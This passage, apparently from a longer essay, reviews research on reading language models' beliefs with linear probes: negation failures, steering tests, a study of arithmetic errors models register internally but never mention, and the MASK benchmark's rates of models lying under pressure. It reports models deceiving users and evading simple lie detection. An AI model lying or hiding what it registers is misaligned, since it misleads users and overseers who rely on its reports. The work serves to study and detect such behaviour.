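Herrmann and Levinstein arrived at their standards after testing two well-known kinds of probe on LLaMA 30B in 2023. Azaria and Mitchell had designed one of them, which learned from labelled sentences about subjects such as animals, cities and companies and had achieved impressive accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that these sentences contained no negations. When they tried their own versions of the probe on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", most versions did worse than guessing. They then added some negated sentences to the training data, but accuracy on common facts was still only 40% to 60%, compared with above 80% without negations.

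A probe can pass a test of accuracy and still do worse than guessing on negated sentences. Such a probe fails a test of coherence, so it has not found truth. It may have learned something like whether the words in a sentence belong together, which they do as much in "the earth doesn't orbit the sun" as in "the earth orbits the sun."

The other probe, which Burns and colleagues had designed, had the reverse problem. It learns without labels. Researchers give it pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and it assigns them scores *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training makes the following as small as possible:

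(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The part in brackets is zero when the scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The rest stops the probe from giving everything 0.5. Herrmann and Levinstein's linear probes reduced the total to between 0.002 and 0.004, making them almost perfectly coherent by this measure. But they sorted statements into true and false with only 53% to 56% accuracy, where 50% was the worst possible result. Too many properties besides truth are coherent in this sense. For example, a probe that tracked whether most Westerners believe a statement would score nearly as well.

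The formula also pushes scores to extremes. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.4², or 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001, so the probe learns to output scores near 0 or 1 whatever the model's own degree of belief. The probe would not help with the folder agent, whose decision depends on whether its credence is 0.95 or 0.995.

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded in 2023 that there was still no lie detector for language models. Results have improved since. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that more capable models had more consistent truth directions, especially under negation, although some models had none. Probes trained on simple statements could also work on logical combinations of statements and on answers to questions.

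### Detecting "true" and detecting "believed"

Even a probe that handled negation perfectly might not be reading beliefs. It is trained to predict the researchers' labels, which record whether each sentence is true. On undisputed sentences, "true", "believed by the model" and "found in many textbooks" nearly always coincide, so high accuracy doesn't show which one the probe detects. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that better data will not fully solve this, because researchers can't label sentences whose truth is in dispute.

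The difference matters when the model is wrong. Suppose the folder agent mistakes a real folder for a copy, although its network has registered clues that the folder is real. A probe that had learned to detect those clues would read "real", and the observer would expect the agent to leave the folder alone, but the agent would delete it.

Researchers can test whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's beliefs by training the model to believe something false. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 documents about a false claim, an ordinary truth probe mostly classified the claim as true. This suggests that the probe was tracking the model's beliefs rather than the truth. However, the probe could also have been detecting whether a claim appears in many texts, as this one did in the training documents.

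A probe's score does not measure the model's credence, because training fits the score to the labels and not to how confident the model is. At best, a score of 0.95 means that 95% of sentences with similar internal activity were true, but the model might be certain of every such sentence.

### A test of all four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against the whole set of standards. They applied linear probes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and to individual attention heads, the small components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Their probes were "controlled", which normally means that researchers compare each probe with one trained on meaningless labels, to check that the probe isn't just good at memorising.

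Large models did well on accuracy, since their internal activity clearly distinguished true statements from false ones, but their coherence was moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence by calibrating the probes, so that the scores could serve as probabilities, and by testing probes trained on one dataset on another. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found little exact coherence inside models, and argues that we should measure departures from it rather than abandon the idea of belief. That seems right for predicting behaviour, which needs close coherence only when a decision is near its threshold.

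On uniformity, training probes on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Earlier, in 2023, Marks and Tegmark had found that the direction could differ even between positive and negative statements about the same cities. The new result suggests that narrow training data caused part of this inconsistency. An observer would still need to check the probe on subjects absent from its training data, because a reading is most useful there.

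The result for use matters most here, because a representation that has no effect on the output can't explain behaviour. Mendozza and Søgaard changed, or "steered", the models' activity along the directions their probes had found, and this reliably changed what the models did. In the example with two numbers, the sentence with *z* = (−1, 0.5) scored 0.12. Adding the direction (2, 1) moves it to (1, 1.5), which scores 0.95. If the sentence is "Penguins can fly" and the model now answers as though it were true, the direction has some influence on the answer. The activity in OLMo 2 1B failed this kind of test.

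Steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but a strong enough push in many directions will change what a network does. To show that the model uses the direction as a belief, steering must change its behaviour as a change of belief would, which depends on what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, but lead them to say different things. This suggests testing the direction by steering a model towards "true" both when it is instructed to answer honestly and when it is instructed to lie. If the direction carries belief, the model should say "yes" more often when honest and less often when lying, whereas a direction that only carries a tendency to say "yes" will shift the answer the same way both times.

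*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports an effect that looks more specifically like belief. After a model had given an answer, the researchers steered its internal activity towards belief or disbelief in that answer. When steered towards disbelief, the model tended to add facts it could check the answer against, such as a person's birthplace, instead of stopping, and it became more likely to retract the answer. Steering towards belief had the opposite effect. Steering along the same direction still influenced retractions after further training had made the model better at admitting errors. Steering is not always this effective. In the maze experiments, editing the agent's internal activity only weakly affected its moves.

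Mendozza and Søgaard found the individual attention heads particularly encouraging. They conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. For predicting a model's behaviour, their work is the best evidence so far that one internal representation can meet all four standards to a useful degree. However, it concerns statements that are plainly true or false, and an agent's decisions often depend on facts about its own situation.

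### Errors that the network registers and the model doesn't mention

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied a situation closer to an agent's, in which an earlier mistake sits unnoticed in the record of its work. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, then made versions in which one of the model's earlier answers was wrong. In one problem, the record had 3 + 3 where it should have had 3 × 3. They tested four small models from the Qwen and Llama families, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

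A linear probe could tell the corrupted records from the clean ones almost perfectly. Goel and colleagues measured the chance that a random corrupted record scores higher than a random clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It was above 0.98 in every model. It remained high on problems not included in the probe's training, and stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error not included in its training.

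The models' answers showed no sign of this. Without extended reasoning, none of the four expressed doubt in 258 attempts. When the researchers required the models to rate their confidence, the ratings fell at the two ends of the scale, and the models were wrong about equally often at either end. Asking for the models' confidence would therefore have revealed nothing about the error, but a probe would have found it.

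But the probe could not predict whether a model would recover from the planted error or carry it through to the final answer. When the researchers compared records of the two outcomes, the probe scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at telling them apart, no better than chance. Having a model redo the corrupted step reduced how often the probe flagged an error, from nearly always to between 32% and 39% of the time, without a matching improvement in the answers.

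"Knowing" may therefore be too strong a word. Goel and colleagues say only that the information is present in a form a probe can read, and leave open whether the model uses it. The signal meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for accuracy but has not yet been shown to meet their standard for use. The models were also weak at the task, solving at most 31% of the problems even when the record contained no planted error, so the error could have changed the outcome in only a few cases.

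The probe still helped somewhat in practice. In one test, whenever it flagged a likely error, the model wrote several versions of the next step and the software kept the one for which the model's internal activity looked least like an error. This corrected four of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and spoiled none, but with other models it occasionally turned a right answer into a wrong one.

### Judging whether a model has lied

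Detecting a lie requires knowing what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it. A model that says something false may therefore be mistaken rather than lying, and it may be lying when it says something true if it believes the opposite. The paper argues that many earlier tests of "honesty" had only measured how much a model knew.

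Each of MASK's 1,500 examples pressures the model to say something false. In one, the model's task would go more smoothly if the US poverty rate in 2020 had been lower than it was. The researchers separately ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record the model as having no belief about the fact and do not count its statement as a lie.

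In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Models trained with more computing power knew more but tended to lie more often. They also answered the neutral questions more consistently, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that it makes sense to study their beliefs. By October 2026, the best models on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *MASK*, avoided lying about 96% of the time.

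That score is easy to misread because it counts everything that isn't a lie, including evasive replies and cases where the model had no clear belief. Scale Labs reports that these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A model that answered the neutral questions at random would score close to 100%, because it would almost never have a belief to contradict, yet an observer could predict very little about its behaviour.

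The method also assumes that the neutral answers reflect what the model believes. If a model gave the same false answer with and without pressure, MASK would record an honest mistake. Ren and colleagues checked their results by asking GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its replies matched their results 84% of the time. This agreement offers some support, but Anthropic's follow-up to the cyberattacks showed that a model can produce a convincing confession from a written record alone.

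A probe might detect consistent lying, since it does not rely on what the model says. But to check that the probe works, researchers need examples in which they already know what the model believes, and these are hard to find for a model that lies consistently. Models with inserted beliefs are probably the best source. Researchers could train a model to believe a false claim, give it a reason to deny the claim, and test whether the probe still classifies the claim as believed.

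### Whether beliefs need an internal form

Interpretationists would say that this search is unnecessary, because a system can have a belief without any single part storing it in a readable form. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief do not require an internal representation, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* inferred useful beliefs from models' answers alone. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, add that methods for looking inside the network are too fragile to establish what a model believes, and that researchers should ground their interpretations in behaviour. The probes that failed on the word "not" illustrate this fragility.

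Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the evidence is different for language models. With people, we have a great deal of behaviour to interpret and little access to the brain. They argue that the reverse is true of language models, whose behaviour is limited because they only produce text and have no body or long-term plans. This argument was stronger in 2024, when they made it. Agents now run commands, send messages and work for hours on one task, so there is far more behaviour to interpret.

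A stronger reply is that even unlimited observation of a system's behaviour can fail to determine what it believes, as the proof about the medical AI shows. In the hardest cases, waiting for the behaviour is also too dangerous. For example, an observer needs to know what an agent believes about a live database before the agent deletes it.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that describing language models as having beliefs would be much less useful if no internal representation met their standards. That seems too strong, because Smolin and Wilder's predictions would be just as accurate if the belief were spread across the network in a way that no probe could read. But researchers would lose a way to check whether the model's answers are sincere.

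The objection is right that a probe isn't enough evidence on its own. The only way to find out whether a direction carries belief is to change it and see whether the model acts differently, so the standard of use is a test of behaviour. Also, only those who can record the network's activity can use probes, and for most leading models that means the company that built them. Other observers have to question the model and watch what it does, or rely on what the company tells them.
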